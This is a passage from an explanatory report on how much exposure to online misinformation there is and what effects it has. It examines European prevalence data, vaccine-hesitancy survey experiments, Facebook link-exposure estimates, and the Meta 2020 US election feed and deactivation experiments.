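The numerators also differ. The American studies counted websites on a list, so they would have missed a video of an invented doctor. SIMODS counted individual claims, including those from accounts that no list covers. The years matter too, because the American figures date mostly from before TikTok became a major source of news, and several platforms cut back their fact-checking in early 2025.

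The older, lower figures are good evidence that few Americans spent much time on fake news websites in 2016, but poor evidence about how often someone who watches health videos in 2026 hears a false claim. The European figures better describe what that viewer encounters, but they do not show that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false.

### Interactions per follower

SIMODS also compared accounts that had repeatedly posted false content ("low-credibility" accounts) with credible accounts. It divided the average number of likes, comments and shares per post by the number of followers. By this measure, low-credibility accounts received about 11 times as many interactions as credible accounts on YouTube, 10 times as many on X and twice as many on TikTok. There was no clear difference on LinkedIn. Science Feedback calls the ratio between the two groups a "misinformation premium" and treats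 it as an indicator of algorithmic amplification.

A gap in interactions is weak evidence that a platform gives false content more exposure. Suppose a conspiracy page and a newspaper each have 10,000 followers, and the platform shows a post from each to 2,000 of them. If 10% of the conspiracy page's readers react and only 2% of the newspaper's do, the page gets 200 interactions and the newspaper 40, a fivefold gap despite equal exposure. When the researchers counted views instead of interactions, the gap narrowed to about five times on YouTube and X but stayed at about two times on TikTok, the only other platform where they had view counts.

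Small accounts also tend to get more reactions per follower than large ones, and the credible accounts were much larger. On X, the credible accounts averaged about a million followers and the low-credibility accounts 115,000. To account for size, the team compared accounts within four size bands. Low-credibility accounts still did better on most platforms, but YouTube's ratio fell to between about 2.4 and 6.6, depending on the band. On TikTok, the two groups differed only among the largest accounts.

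The way the team chose accounts may also inflate the ratio. One of its two lists contained the accounts with the most total views, and a small account can get onto such a list only if its posts do unusually well for its size. The other list, drawn from fact-checkers' experience, gave similar results, but fact-checkers are also more likely to know about a small account if its posts go viral.

Science Feedback's *An unfair (algorithmic?) advantage*, an earlier and more cautious analysis of 195 accounts before the 2024 European elections, found 3.2 times as many interactions per follower for low-credibility accounts on Facebook and 1.4 times as many views on YouTube. It noted that reach has no natural baseline, that some audiences are more active, and that visitors can arrive through links outside the platform. It still considered ranking the most likely cause, partly because a YouTube executive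 said in 2018 that recommendations drove more than 70% of views. Ranking could therefore produce such a gap, but a chronological feed might too if low-credibility accounts have more active followers.

From spring 2025 to early 2026, low-credibility accounts on X gained followers faster than credible ones, at 1.4% a month against 0.4%. On TikTok, the credible accounts grew faster, at 4.3% a month against 1.6%.

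### The dispute over how much it matters

In June 2024, *Nature* published the review by Budak and colleagues in the same issue as a commentary that called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think, according to Scientific American. Budak and colleagues argued that exposure to misinformation is low and concentrated in a fringe that often seeks it out. They also argued that correlations do not show that misinformation causes broader social problems, though they did not call it harmless. They thought that politicians and television often spread false claims to far more people than social media reaches directly, and that exaggerated fears about the average user distract from heavy consumers of misinformation.

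In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024; in print in *American Psychologist*, 2025), Ecker, Tay and colleagues replied that policymakers could conclude from such arguments that they can safely ignore the problem. The researchers argue that misinformation affects important beliefs and behaviours and that its prevalence is "nonnegligible if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied".

The definition of false content makes a large difference. Adding borderline posts to the false ones raises the SIMODS figure from 25% to 40.5% on TikTok and from 15% to 29% on Facebook. Fact-checkers also never flag many misleading stories about vaccines, and the next section covers the effects of those stories. But a broader definition requires more judgement, and Uscinski complains that researchers sometimes treat views they dislike as false. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts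 as "reasonably inclusive", and more data on exposure alone will not resolve it.

Ecker and colleagues have the better case on the amount of exposure in recent years, because an estimate based on 490 websites is weak evidence about false claims in short videos. The European data do not weaken the argument by Budak and colleagues that exposure is concentrated in a small group, because SIMODS sampled posts, not people. A false video with a million views may have reached a million people once, or a much smaller group who watch such videos every day. The difference matters for the theories of harm because people who see a false claim once may forget it, while repeated exposure is more likely to leave a lasting belief.

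### What platforms will not share

Researchers could settle the question of concentration if they had the companies' logs. The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to help. Article 40 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualified researchers access to publicly available data. It also provides for access to non-public data, and the European Commission opened a portal for those applications in late 2025.

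In December 2024, the SIMODS team asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 public posts per language. Only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube later let the team search their data, but not draw a random sample. X refused in January 2025, saying that the project did not meet the law's requirements, and had not answered the team's appeal by February 2026.

In January 2026 the team used the portal to ask each platform how much money individual accounts earned. No platform had replied by the time the team published its report that March, so it had to infer payments from public signs such as adverts on recent videos. By that measure, 81% of the eligible low-credibility channels on YouTube earned advertising money, compared with 90% of the credible ones.

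Data are scarcer still outside rich countries. Budak and colleagues expect more exposure to false content there, since many of these countries have fewer trustworthy news outlets and platforms spend less on moderating content in them. In 2020, only 13% of the hours that Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the United States. In 2021, it offered its service in 110 languages but had people reviewing posts in only 70.

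Estimates from one country can be a poor guide to another, even within the EU. In October 2025, false posts made up about 39% of the TikTok sample in France, 17% in Spain and roughly 10% in Poland. Some researchers expect higher figures in India and Nigeria, but no comparable survey exists for either country.

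## Survey experiments and estimates scaled up to a population

Survey experiments test whether people believe what they see, which exposure data don't measure. Researchers show a false claim to some participants, chosen at random.

### How the experiments work

In the usual design, a few thousand volunteers read either a false headline or something harmless. Both groups then rate the claim's accuracy and report, for example, how likely they are to get vaccinated.

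Porter, Velez and Wood (2023), in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, ran one of the largest such experiments, with 10,600 people, in June and July 2021. Participants went through three rounds, each on a different false claim about COVID-19 vaccines. In each round, they were randomly assigned to see nothing, the false claim, or the false claim followed by a fact-check, and then rated the claim's accuracy on a four-point scale. After the first round, they also rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to take a vaccine.

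Seeing a false claim made beliefs less accurate by 0.09 points on the four-point scale. The fact-checks made them more accurate by 0.16 points, which more than offset that loss. Many participants had probably met the claims before, which would make the measured effect of seeing them smaller. Among those who saw neither a claim nor a fact-check, 51% agreed that the Gates Foundation would make enormous profits from the vaccines, and 36% agreed that mRNA vaccines permanently alter DNA.

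The false claims had no detectable effect on the intention to get vaccinated, but the experiment could have missed a sizeable one. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27 s.d., which is a drop of about 13 percentage points if 60% of people intend to get vaccinated. It would most likely have missed a drop of one or two points.

### Repetition

People tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. According to van der Linden and colleagues, it occurs in all age groups, outside the laboratory (for example, with text messages), and even with statements that people know to be false. Belief rises most over the first few exposures. *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an evidence summary commissioned by the UK's Government Office for Science, describes a related effect, "illusory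 consensus", in which people who repeatedly see a fringe opinion start to think that most others hold it.

A ranking system could produce both effects by showing a user many posts that make the same claim. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022) tested whether the extra belief changes what people do. They invented the headlines so that nobody could have seen them before. One said that a former Pfizer employee had died in a suspicious car crash just before exposing the vaccine's dangerous side effects. Some of the 1,548 participants saw their headline once, and others saw it twice, about three days apart.

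Repetition raised the average accuracy rating of the anti-vaccine headlines from 2.18 to 2.56 on a five-point scale, an effect of 0.33 s.d. Because 3 meant "I don't know", the average reader still thought the headline was probably false. Repetition also slightly raised the ratings of headlines that exaggerated the vaccine's benefits, but that increase could have been due to chance.

The extra belief did not make people less willing to get vaccinated. The researchers found almost no correlation (−0.02) between how accurate people thought a false headline was and whether they intended to get vaccinated. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it pools headlines for and against vaccination. If believing pro-vaccine headlines raised intentions and believing anti-vaccine headlines lowered them, the correlation could be close to zero even though beliefs mattered.

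### Do false claims put people off vaccines?

The best-known evidence that false posts reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated comes from Sahil Loomba and colleagues (2021), who surveyed 8,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States in September 2020. In each country, 3,000 people saw false posts about COVID-19 vaccines that had circulated widely that summer, and 1,000 saw accurate information. Dunning reports in *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*, an Imperial College London news release, that 54.1% of the British respondents and 42.5% of the Americans had said beforehand that they would definitely accept a vaccine. After they saw the false posts, these figures dropped by 6.2 and 6.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated at the time that herd immunity would require at least 55% acceptance, so a loss of that size would have mattered.

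de Saint Laurent and colleagues doubt that the false posts alone caused the drop. Participants saw five posts, and after each one the survey asked whether it made them less inclined to get vaccinated, whether they agreed with it and whether they trusted it. Repeating such questions could itself suggest an answer. The vaccine was also hypothetical, because neither country would approve one for several months.

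In their own experiments, they hid the purpose better by telling participants that the study was about reactions to news stories and by placing the question on COVID-19 vaccination among others about exercise, screen time and giving to charity. In June 2021, 1,269 unvaccinated people in six mostly English-speaking countries each saw either one invented headline about the vaccines and two neutral true ones, or three neutral ones. The anti-vaccine headlines did not lower intentions to get vaccinated. A further experiment found the same for true headlines. When the researchers pooled the two experiments with invented headlines, people who had seen one were slightly more willing to get vaccinated (4.86 against 4.71 on a seven-point scale), but they considered the evidence for this increase weak.

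The dates may explain much of the disagreement. In September 2020, few people knew anything about any particular vaccine, so one alarming post could be much of what they had heard. By June 2021, people had heard months of arguments about vaccines. An earlier experiment by two members of the same team, Greene and Murphy, fits this account. A false headline about spying through a contact-tracing app reduced intentions to download the app by 5%, while a false story about a vaccine conspiracy had no detectable effect on vaccination intentions. If false claims do most of their damage when a subject is new, most of the damage happens before fact-checkers and automated filters are ready.

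### False political stories

*“Fake news” may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* (2020) reports a political version of these experiments, run in the weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Nearly 3,000 respondents took part in the final survey. Each was randomly assigned an article about food or one of two false stories. One claimed that the financier George Soros was funding a caravan of migrants from Central America. The other suggested that Jared Kushner, Donald Trump's son-in-law, was involved in the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

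Each false story made its readers more likely to believe its central claim. The Kushner story persuaded supporters of both parties, but Democrats more than Republicans. Neither story changed how people felt about the two parties or about the media.

Readers of the false stories also said they were more likely to vote, though the survey did not ask whom they would vote for. The increase was similar whether the story favoured the reader's party or the opposing one. If false stories raise turnout about equally on both sides, the gains will mostly cancel out.

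These results fit the argument that partisans collect convenient facts without changing their loyalties, but reading one article once is a weak test of it. A programming error in an earlier survey gave every respondent a lesson in spotting false news that the researchers had meant for only some of them, and this may also have reduced the effects.

The same project recorded which websites respondents visited. People who had visited untrustworthy sites trusted the media less and had more polarised feelings about the parties than others did, but reading one false story in the experiment produced neither difference. Distrustful people may seek out such sites, or the sites may change attitudes only after months of reading. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations.

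Correcting false beliefs is another way to test whether beliefs drive votes. In a study by Nyhan and others that de Saint Laurent and colleagues describe, fact-checks of Trump's 2016 campaign claims improved his supporters' knowledge of the facts but did not change their opinion of him or their intention to vote for him. The Illinois respondents who heard the true figures on welfare reacted in much the same way.

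*The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025) also found that misinformation affected beliefs more than policy opinions. In its first experiment, about 200 people read a message about how strongly scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and some of them then read misinformation. Those who read it estimated scientists' agreement at 82.7 on average, on a 100-point scale, compared with 89.6 for the others. They were also slightly less sure that the climate is changing. Their worry and support for action were lower too, but by amounts that could be due to chance. With so few participants, the experiment can't settle whether the misinformation affected those attitudes.

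### What the reviews add

van der Linden and colleagues reviewed the evidence on health and other subjects and found that the effects shrink along the chain. Misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, much smaller ones on attitudes and small ones on intentions, and few studies measure behaviour at all. This makes sense if a belief is only one of many reasons for an action. Someone can accept a new claim about side effects and still get vaccinated because a doctor recommends it or because they fear the disease more.

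According to Baird and colleagues, a systematic review by Schmid, Altay and Scherer (2023) examined 64 randomised trials with 37,552 participants and found that health misinformation damaged knowledge, attitudes or intentions in 49% of cases. Some of the other 51% may also have involved harm, because the average trial had fewer than 600 participants and could have missed small effects. If a trial of that size splits participants into two equal groups and asks a yes-or-no question, the groups must differ by about eight percentage points for researchers to distinguish the difference from chance. The 49% figure also combines effects on knowledge, which is fairly easy to change, with effects on intentions, which are harder to change.

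Baird and colleagues collected 228 reviews, of which 61% concerned health. They warn that there is much less research on democracy and climate, and that this reflects what researchers chose to study, not which harms matter most. Part of the gap is practical, since the experts they consulted pointed out that researchers can't expose a random half of a country to disinformation during a real election. The experts also noted that it is hard to convince people of claims that contradict their existing beliefs, which limits the effect of any one post.

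### From the survey to ordinary life

Survey experiments measure the effect of a claim that participants had to look at. In Porter and colleagues' experiment, people who received a video could not move on immediately, whereas on a phone many would have scrolled past it after a second. The effect per view in a real feed is therefore probably smaller. It could also be larger, since a claim from a trusted friend may persuade people more than the same claim from a research team.

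In most experiments, participants also answer questions within minutes of seeing the material, and persuasion tends to decay. Porter and colleagues recontacted participants in seven countries after two weeks. At first, people who had seen a fact-check were 0.08 points more accurate on the four-point scale than people who had seen nothing. Two weeks later the difference was 0.03 points, or 39% of the original, and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

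The researchers could not measure how quickly the effect of the false claims wore off, because they had a duty to correct any falsehood they showed. Everyone who had seen one received a fact-check before leaving. Researchers running similar experiments have the same duty, so evidence on the lasting effect of false claims is scarce. On social media, a user may see the claim again the next day, before the first impression has faded.

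Even a lasting change in intention may not change behaviour. Stated intentions predict health screening attendance and drinking fairly well but imperfectly. Some people who mean to get vaccinated never book an appointment, and some who intend to refuse get vaccinated because an employer requires it. Participants may also guess what the researchers think about vaccines and answer to please them. An experiment that lowers the share intending to get vaccinated by two points could therefore lower actual vaccination by one point or not at all.

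*Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) tests corrections outside the laboratory by comparing social media users who received informative advertisements with users who did not. The advertisements roughly tripled the odds that users held an accurate belief about the subject, such as the legitimacy of the 2020 election, and the odds that their attitude agreed with the advertisement. They had no significant effect on what people intended to do. However, only four of the tests measured intentions, and the differences between the effects on beliefs, attitudes and intentions could have been due to chance.

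Behaviour can also come before belief. Van der Linden and colleagues cite two meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others) in which conspiracy beliefs had small effects on behaviour. One of them also found that people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted whether they later believed conspiracy theories about it. For example, someone who had stopped wearing a mask might have welcomed a theory that justified it.

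### Small effects and large audiences

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024), in the journal *Science*, estimated how much content on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021. They defined the impact of a post as

impact = number of views × effect per view

With invented numbers, a mild but popular story can do more damage than an outrageous lie:

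| | Views | Effect of one view on vaccination intention | People who no longer intend to get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False post | 1 million | −1.5 percentage points | 15,000 |
| Misleading news story | 50 million | −0.3 percentage points | 150,000 |

The story is a fifth as persuasive as the false post but has 50 times as many views, so its impact is ten times as large.

Allen, Watts and Rand measured the effect per view in two experiments, described in VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. In the first, 8,603 Americans reported their willingness to take a vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 posts that fact-checkers had debunked. A single false post lowered willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly by party, age, gender or initial willingness, but it varied a great deal from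 one post to another. In the second experiment, 10,122 Americans did the same with 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely.

To predict the effect of thousands of headlines they had not tested, the researchers asked other people to rate the tested headlines on how surprising, plausible and familiar they were, which party they favoured, and whether they suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the last rating consistently predicted how much a headline changed intentions to get vaccinated. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but after controlling for the suggestion of harm, the researchers detected no further effect of falsity. Whether the headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality website also made no significant difference. In the earlier experiment with invented sources, the source strongly affected how reliable people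 found a headline, which suggests that people can distrust a headline and still become less willing to get vaccinated after reading it.

Using crowd ratings and language-processing software, they predicted the effect of 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that Facebook users had publicly shared more than 100 times in the first three months of 2021. They then combined each predicted effect with Facebook's data on the link's views to calculate the average effect across about 233 million American users.

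The links had 2.7 billion views. Links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as false or taken out of context accounted for 8.7 million of those views, or 0.3%, and all links to low-credibility websites accounted for 5.1%. The most-viewed link, the *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, had 54.9 million views. That was more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

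According to CIDRAP's report on the study, links that fact-checkers had flagged lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged links that raised doubts about the vaccine lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

AAAS's *Studied on social media*, a news release from the publisher of *Science*, misstates the ratio of 46 when it describes the misleading unflagged content as 46 times "more effective" at driving vaccine hesitancy. The flagged links were more harmful per view, and the unflagged links did more damage in total only because so many more people saw them.

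### Testing the estimate

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the smaller published figure of 0.05 points. Dividing 8.7 million views by 233 million users gives about 0.04 views each, and multiplying that by the 1.5-point effect of a false post gives about 0.06 points. Most users never saw a flagged link, so the estimate barely depends on how the effects of several links add up.

The larger figure depends much more on the assumption that the effects of different links add up, which treats the twentieth worrying headline a person reads as being as persuasive as the first. If each headline lowers intention by 0.3 points and somebody sees 20, addition gives six points. The true figure could be two or three if later headlines mostly repeat what the reader has already taken in. Exposure to vaccine-sceptical material was very concentrated in earlier years, and the people who see the most of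 it may already have decided against the vaccine, in which case more headlines could not put them off. In the first experiment, people with low initial willingness reacted about as much as others, but the experiment showed each of them a single post.

Lower attention and the passage of time probably also reduce the effect. A view on Facebook may be only a glance, while the participants had to answer a question about the headline. Many Americans could not get a vaccine until the spring of 2021, so the effect of a headline seen in January had months to fade. If worrying headlines lost their influence as fast as the fact-checks in Porter and colleagues' experiment, the effect would shrink from 2.3 points to about 0.9 in two weeks, unless people saw new ones.

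Other omissions push the estimate down. The data covered only links and left out videos, photos and plain text posted directly on Facebook. They also left out links with fewer than 100 public shares, where a good deal of fringe material may circulate. VaccineNation describes the result as a lower bound for this reason, which is too strong because the errors that push the estimate up could be larger.

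The estimate also counts only the links that discouraged vaccination. Some of the 2.7 billion views were of articles that may have encouraged it, so the figure does not measure the net effect of Facebook's vaccine news. It also does not account for what people would have learned elsewhere. Some people who saw the *Tribune* headline on Facebook would otherwise have heard about the doctor on television or from a friend.

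Estimating vaccinations from intentions adds more uncertainty. MIT Sloan reports an exploratory calculation that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen calls this a "back-of-the-envelope estimate". A 2.3-point drop in vaccination intentions among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, so 3 million implies that somewhat more than half of the lost intentions became lost vaccinations. The experiments did not record whether anybody got vaccinated, so they cannot confirm that share. AAAS's release nonetheless says the study estimated the effect on "vaccination uptake". Later sections cover studies that use vaccination records, including comparisons of American counties.

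### True stories, false impressions

Most of the estimated effect came from stories that were accurate but misleading, often from mainstream outlets. The *Tribune* article acknowledged that the cause of the doctor's death was uncertain, but most people who saw it on Facebook probably read only the headline. Penn Engineering reports a political example from Allen, who says that the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election was about military ballots found in the rubbish, most of them votes for Trump. The story was true, but the headline left out that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. Nobody has estimated the story's effect in the same way, but it could plausibly have supported the belief that officials rigged the count.

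This complicates the claim that false beliefs caused the harm. The experiments measured people's intentions before and after they saw a headline, but not what the headline led them to believe. One reader of the *Tribune* headline may have concluded, without evidence, that the vaccine killed the doctor. Another may have correctly understood that the cause was unknown and decided, perhaps too cautiously, to wait for the investigation. Both would count towards the 2.28 points, but only the first held a false belief.

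Official statements can have a similar effect, even without amplification by a platform. Nautilus' *Vaccine hesitancy in an era of misinformation* describes a survey experiment with two versions of a CDC statement on vaccines and autism. The older version said that scientific evidence for a link was lacking, and the newer one stressed uncertainty. People who read the newer version thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated, whatever their politics.

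Removing falsehoods does little about such content. Allen has suggested that platforms review posts from the accounts with the most followers first, and let users add notes to misleading posts. But a platform that hid accurate news stories because they discouraged vaccination would suppress information that citizens may want, including about side effects that turn out to be real. Allen, Watts and Rand acknowledge the conflict with free expression and say they have no simple solution. Rand puts some of the responsibility on journalists, who could ask whether a headline will mislead readers as well as whether it is true.

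### Facebook's content and its ranking

The estimate concerns what Americans saw on Facebook, whatever the reason they saw it. A link's views depend on how many people follow the newspaper, how many of them share the story, and where the ranking system places it in each feed. The effect of ranking alone would be

impact of ranking = (views with ranking − views under a baseline) × effect per view

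If a chronological feed would have shown the *Tribune* story 45 million times, ranking added about 10 million of its 55 million views and caused less than a fifth of its effect. If a chronological feed would have shown it 60 million times, ranking kept some people from seeing it. Allen, Watts and Rand did not have a chronological baseline, so their figures are compatible with either case.

Their result for flagged links depends on ranking in a different way. Facebook moved links lower in the feed once fact-checkers had flagged them, which partly explains why they had so few views. Few people may also have come across them in the first place. The figure of 0.05 points therefore describes false posts after Facebook had acted against them, not the harm they would have done otherwise. To isolate the effect of ranking, someone has to change it for a large random group of users and compare what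 they see with what other users see. Only Facebook's owner, Meta, could do that from inside the platform.

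## Experiments run with Meta during the 2020 US election

In the weeks around the presidential election of 3 November 2020, Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of randomly chosen volunteers and paid others to stop using one of the platforms. Academics from outside the company designed the experiments with Meta's researchers and surveyed the volunteers. This was a rare chance to measure how changing a real ranking system affected what users believed, since Twitter's internal experiment had recorded only what people saw.

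### Terms of the collaboration

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 other researchers, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The academics proposed the questions and designs. Meta could reject a proposal only if it was illegal, threatened privacy or was not feasible, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) adds that the lead academics made the final decisions about the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block publication.

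Meta still ran the platforms, helped write the analysis code, supplied many of the co-authors and paid the costs. The academics took no money for the project, but Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) disclose in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* that nine of the academic authors had other ties to Meta, such as grants, consulting work or shares.

The teams preregistered their analyses, filing a plan before they had the data. Without such a plan, researchers can try many analyses and report the one with the most striking result. Allcott and colleagues filed their plan on 22 September 2020, the day before Meta began deactivating accounts.

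Meta recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of their feeds. Participants had consented and could withdraw later. An ethics board at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, approved the project, and the researchers planned to stop early if they saw unexpectedly large effects on participants' welfare.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. Iyer quotes him as saying that the studies were rigorous and "path-breaking", but that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence. The agreement prevented Meta from suppressing embarrassing results, but the company still changed Facebook while the experiments ran, which later caused a dispute.

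| What Meta changed | Volunteers | Dates in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed in place of the ranked one | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 24 September to 23 December |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | 24 September to 23 December |
| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 24 September to 23 December |
| Account deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram | 23 September to 4 November |

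These totals include the comparison groups. In the three feed experiments, the researchers measured attitudes after election day, while the feeds were still different.

### A chronological feed

Andrew Guess of Princeton led the experiment that bears most directly on amplification. A randomly chosen group of volunteers saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ranked feed. The chronological group used Facebook and Instagram much less, and some turned to TikTok and YouTube instead.

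Cunningham (2023), who analysed the results in a blog post, reports that about 3% of what people saw on Facebook's ranked feed came from untrustworthy sources, meaning sources with a record of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Iyer reports that the chronological feed raised this share by more than two thirds, to roughly 5%, and cut the share of uncivil posts almost by half. Ranking therefore reduced the share of untrustworthy sources but increased the share of uncivil posts. The Twitter audits similarly found that ranking amplified hostile posts more consistently than unreliable links.

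Engagement ranking alone probably does not explain why untrustworthy sources did worse on the ranked feed, because Facebook also penalised sources that broke its rules. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), another study from the same project, describes the policy. If a Page (a public account that people follow) received two false ratings from fact-checkers within 90 days, or a group received three, Facebook showed its later posts to fewer people. A chronological feed presumably removed this penalty along with the rest of the ranking. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of engagement ranking and the penalty, and cannot show the effect of either alone.

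The chronological group saw more untrustworthy content, but its members were about as good as the others at telling true claims from false ones. There was also no detectable change in their views of the election's legitimacy, their knowledge of the news or their dislike of the other party's supporters. The difference in exposure was modest, however. In a parallel experiment, Nyhan and colleagues recorded that ordinary feeds showed volunteers about 267 posts a day, so a 3% share of untrustworthy content would be about eight posts. If the chronological group saw a fifth fewer posts because it spent less time on Facebook, it saw about 11 untrustworthy posts a day.

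### No reshared posts

Guess's team also removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users. They saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They rated the accuracy of factual claims much as other volunteers did. The researchers detected no change in these users' trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate or support for political violence.

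Knowledge of recent news did fall, by 0.07 standard deviations, according to Cunningham. Guess told Princeton SPIA that reshared posts come more often from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so people who see them are better informed on balance. The drop was clear among the volunteers, but the researchers were less sure that it would hold for Facebook users in general (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023).

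A platform that removed reshares to fight falsehood would therefore risk removing more true news than false. That would also harm democracy if, as the theory of accountability holds, voters need to know what has happened to judge a government.

### Fewer like-minded sources

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether people become extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. Using Facebook's estimates of users' politics, they lowered the ranking of posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared a volunteer's leaning. These posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what volunteers saw. Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, and posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. Volunteers reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

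As a side effect, the share of posts from "misinformation repeat offenders" (sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation) fell from 0.76% to 0.55%, or from about two posts a day to 1.4. These shares are much lower than the 3% in the chronological experiment, presumably because the two teams defined unreliable sources differently.

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on eight main outcomes, which included dislike of the other party's supporters, belief in false claims, and opinions about misconduct in the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero. The eighth was a slight rise in how closely people's votes and opinions of the candidates matched their ideology, which could have been due to chance. The researchers also tested whether the effects differed by characteristics such as ideology, political knowledge or digital skills,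 and none of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant after they adjusted for the number of tests.

This experiment is strong evidence that a three-month reduction in like-minded content does little, but it is a weak test of the effects of false content. By mid-November, the average volunteer had missed only about 30 posts from repeat offenders. Even if each post was quite persuasive, the effect of so few would hardly show up in an average.

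### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Allcott and colleagues tested a much larger change by paying people to stop using Facebook or Instagram. Participants had to use the platform for over 15 minutes a day and be willing to stop for money. A random 27% received $150 to stay off for six weeks, until the day after the election. The rest received $25 to stay off for the first week, so the two groups differed for five weeks. About 15% to 20% of the six-week group still used the platform on a typical day, compared with nearly 90% of the others. The published estimates correct for this incomplete compliance, which makes them somewhat larger than intention-to-treat effects.

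People who left Facebook moved about a quarter of the time they had spent there to Instagram, other social apps and news apps. They also reported getting political information from online news sites and television slightly less often than before, perhaps because Facebook had been leading them to those sources.

Leaving Facebook had opposite effects on two kinds of knowledge:

| Measure | Effect of leaving Facebook | What the researchers asked |
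|---|---|---|
| News knowledge | −0.098 s.d. | Which recent events had really happened |
| Fact knowledge | +0.042 s.d. | Which widely shared claims were true, and which were false |

The evidence for the fall in news knowledge is strong. The gain in fact knowledge is statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers' planned correction for testing many outcomes. Without such a correction, a few outcomes are likely to look significant by chance.

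Allcott and colleagues also looked at the claims one by one. People who had left Facebook were no less likely to believe the true ones, but they were less likely to believe three of the false ones: a claim that evidence on a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son proved Biden had taken bribes, a personal smear against Biden, and a claim that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots in the election. This is the pattern one would expect if Facebook spreads false beliefs, and it is the project's most direct evidence that it does. The effect is small, though, since the gap in fact knowledge between college graduates and other people was 0.57 s.d., about 14 times as large.

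Belief in the fraud claim fell, but trust in the election did not measurably rise. Allcott and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with six statements about elections and free speech, including that officials conduct elections without fraud. Leaving either platform changed the combined score by less than 0.04 standard deviations, and the result for the fraud statement alone was similar. Among heavier Facebook users, however, access to the platform lowered trust in the election.

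Republicans who left the platforms seemed at first to trust the election more than other Republicans did. But trust among Republicans was falling quickly in the two weeks after the vote, and those who had left the platforms tended to answer the survey sooner. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for response date.

The null result also covers only Facebook's effect on trust before the vote. Participants got their accounts back on 4 November, just as Trump's supporters were starting the "Stop the Steal" campaign against the election result, so the experiment cannot show what Facebook did in the two months between the vote and the attack on the Capitol.

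Allcott and colleagues estimated that leaving Facebook reduced support for Trump by about as much as if 1.3% of Trump voters had switched to Biden. The 95% interval excludes zero, but the result narrowly missed the stricter threshold they had set in advance. If the effect is real, it could matter in a close election, but the experiment could not show whether false posts, campaign advertising or friends' opinions produced it. Leaving Facebook also made people post less about politics and sign fewer online petitions. It had no detectable effect on turnout, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than about 1.6 percentage points.

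### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

While the experiments ran, Meta was also changing Facebook for everybody else. Expecting trouble over the election, it introduced emergency measures that staff called "break the glass", such as a "virality circuit breaker" to slow the spread of misinformation. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 such changes to the feed. They argue that the changes undermined the chronological feed experiment, because the ranked feed used for comparison had less misinformation than usual and Guess's team had not reported this.

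Bagchi and colleagues measured the difference with a separate Meta dataset of links that users had shared at least 100 times. They compared views of news from trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets over about a year. After election day, the untrustworthy share of views fell by around 24% and stayed lower until early March 2021. Guess's team had found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency measures may account for much of this gap.

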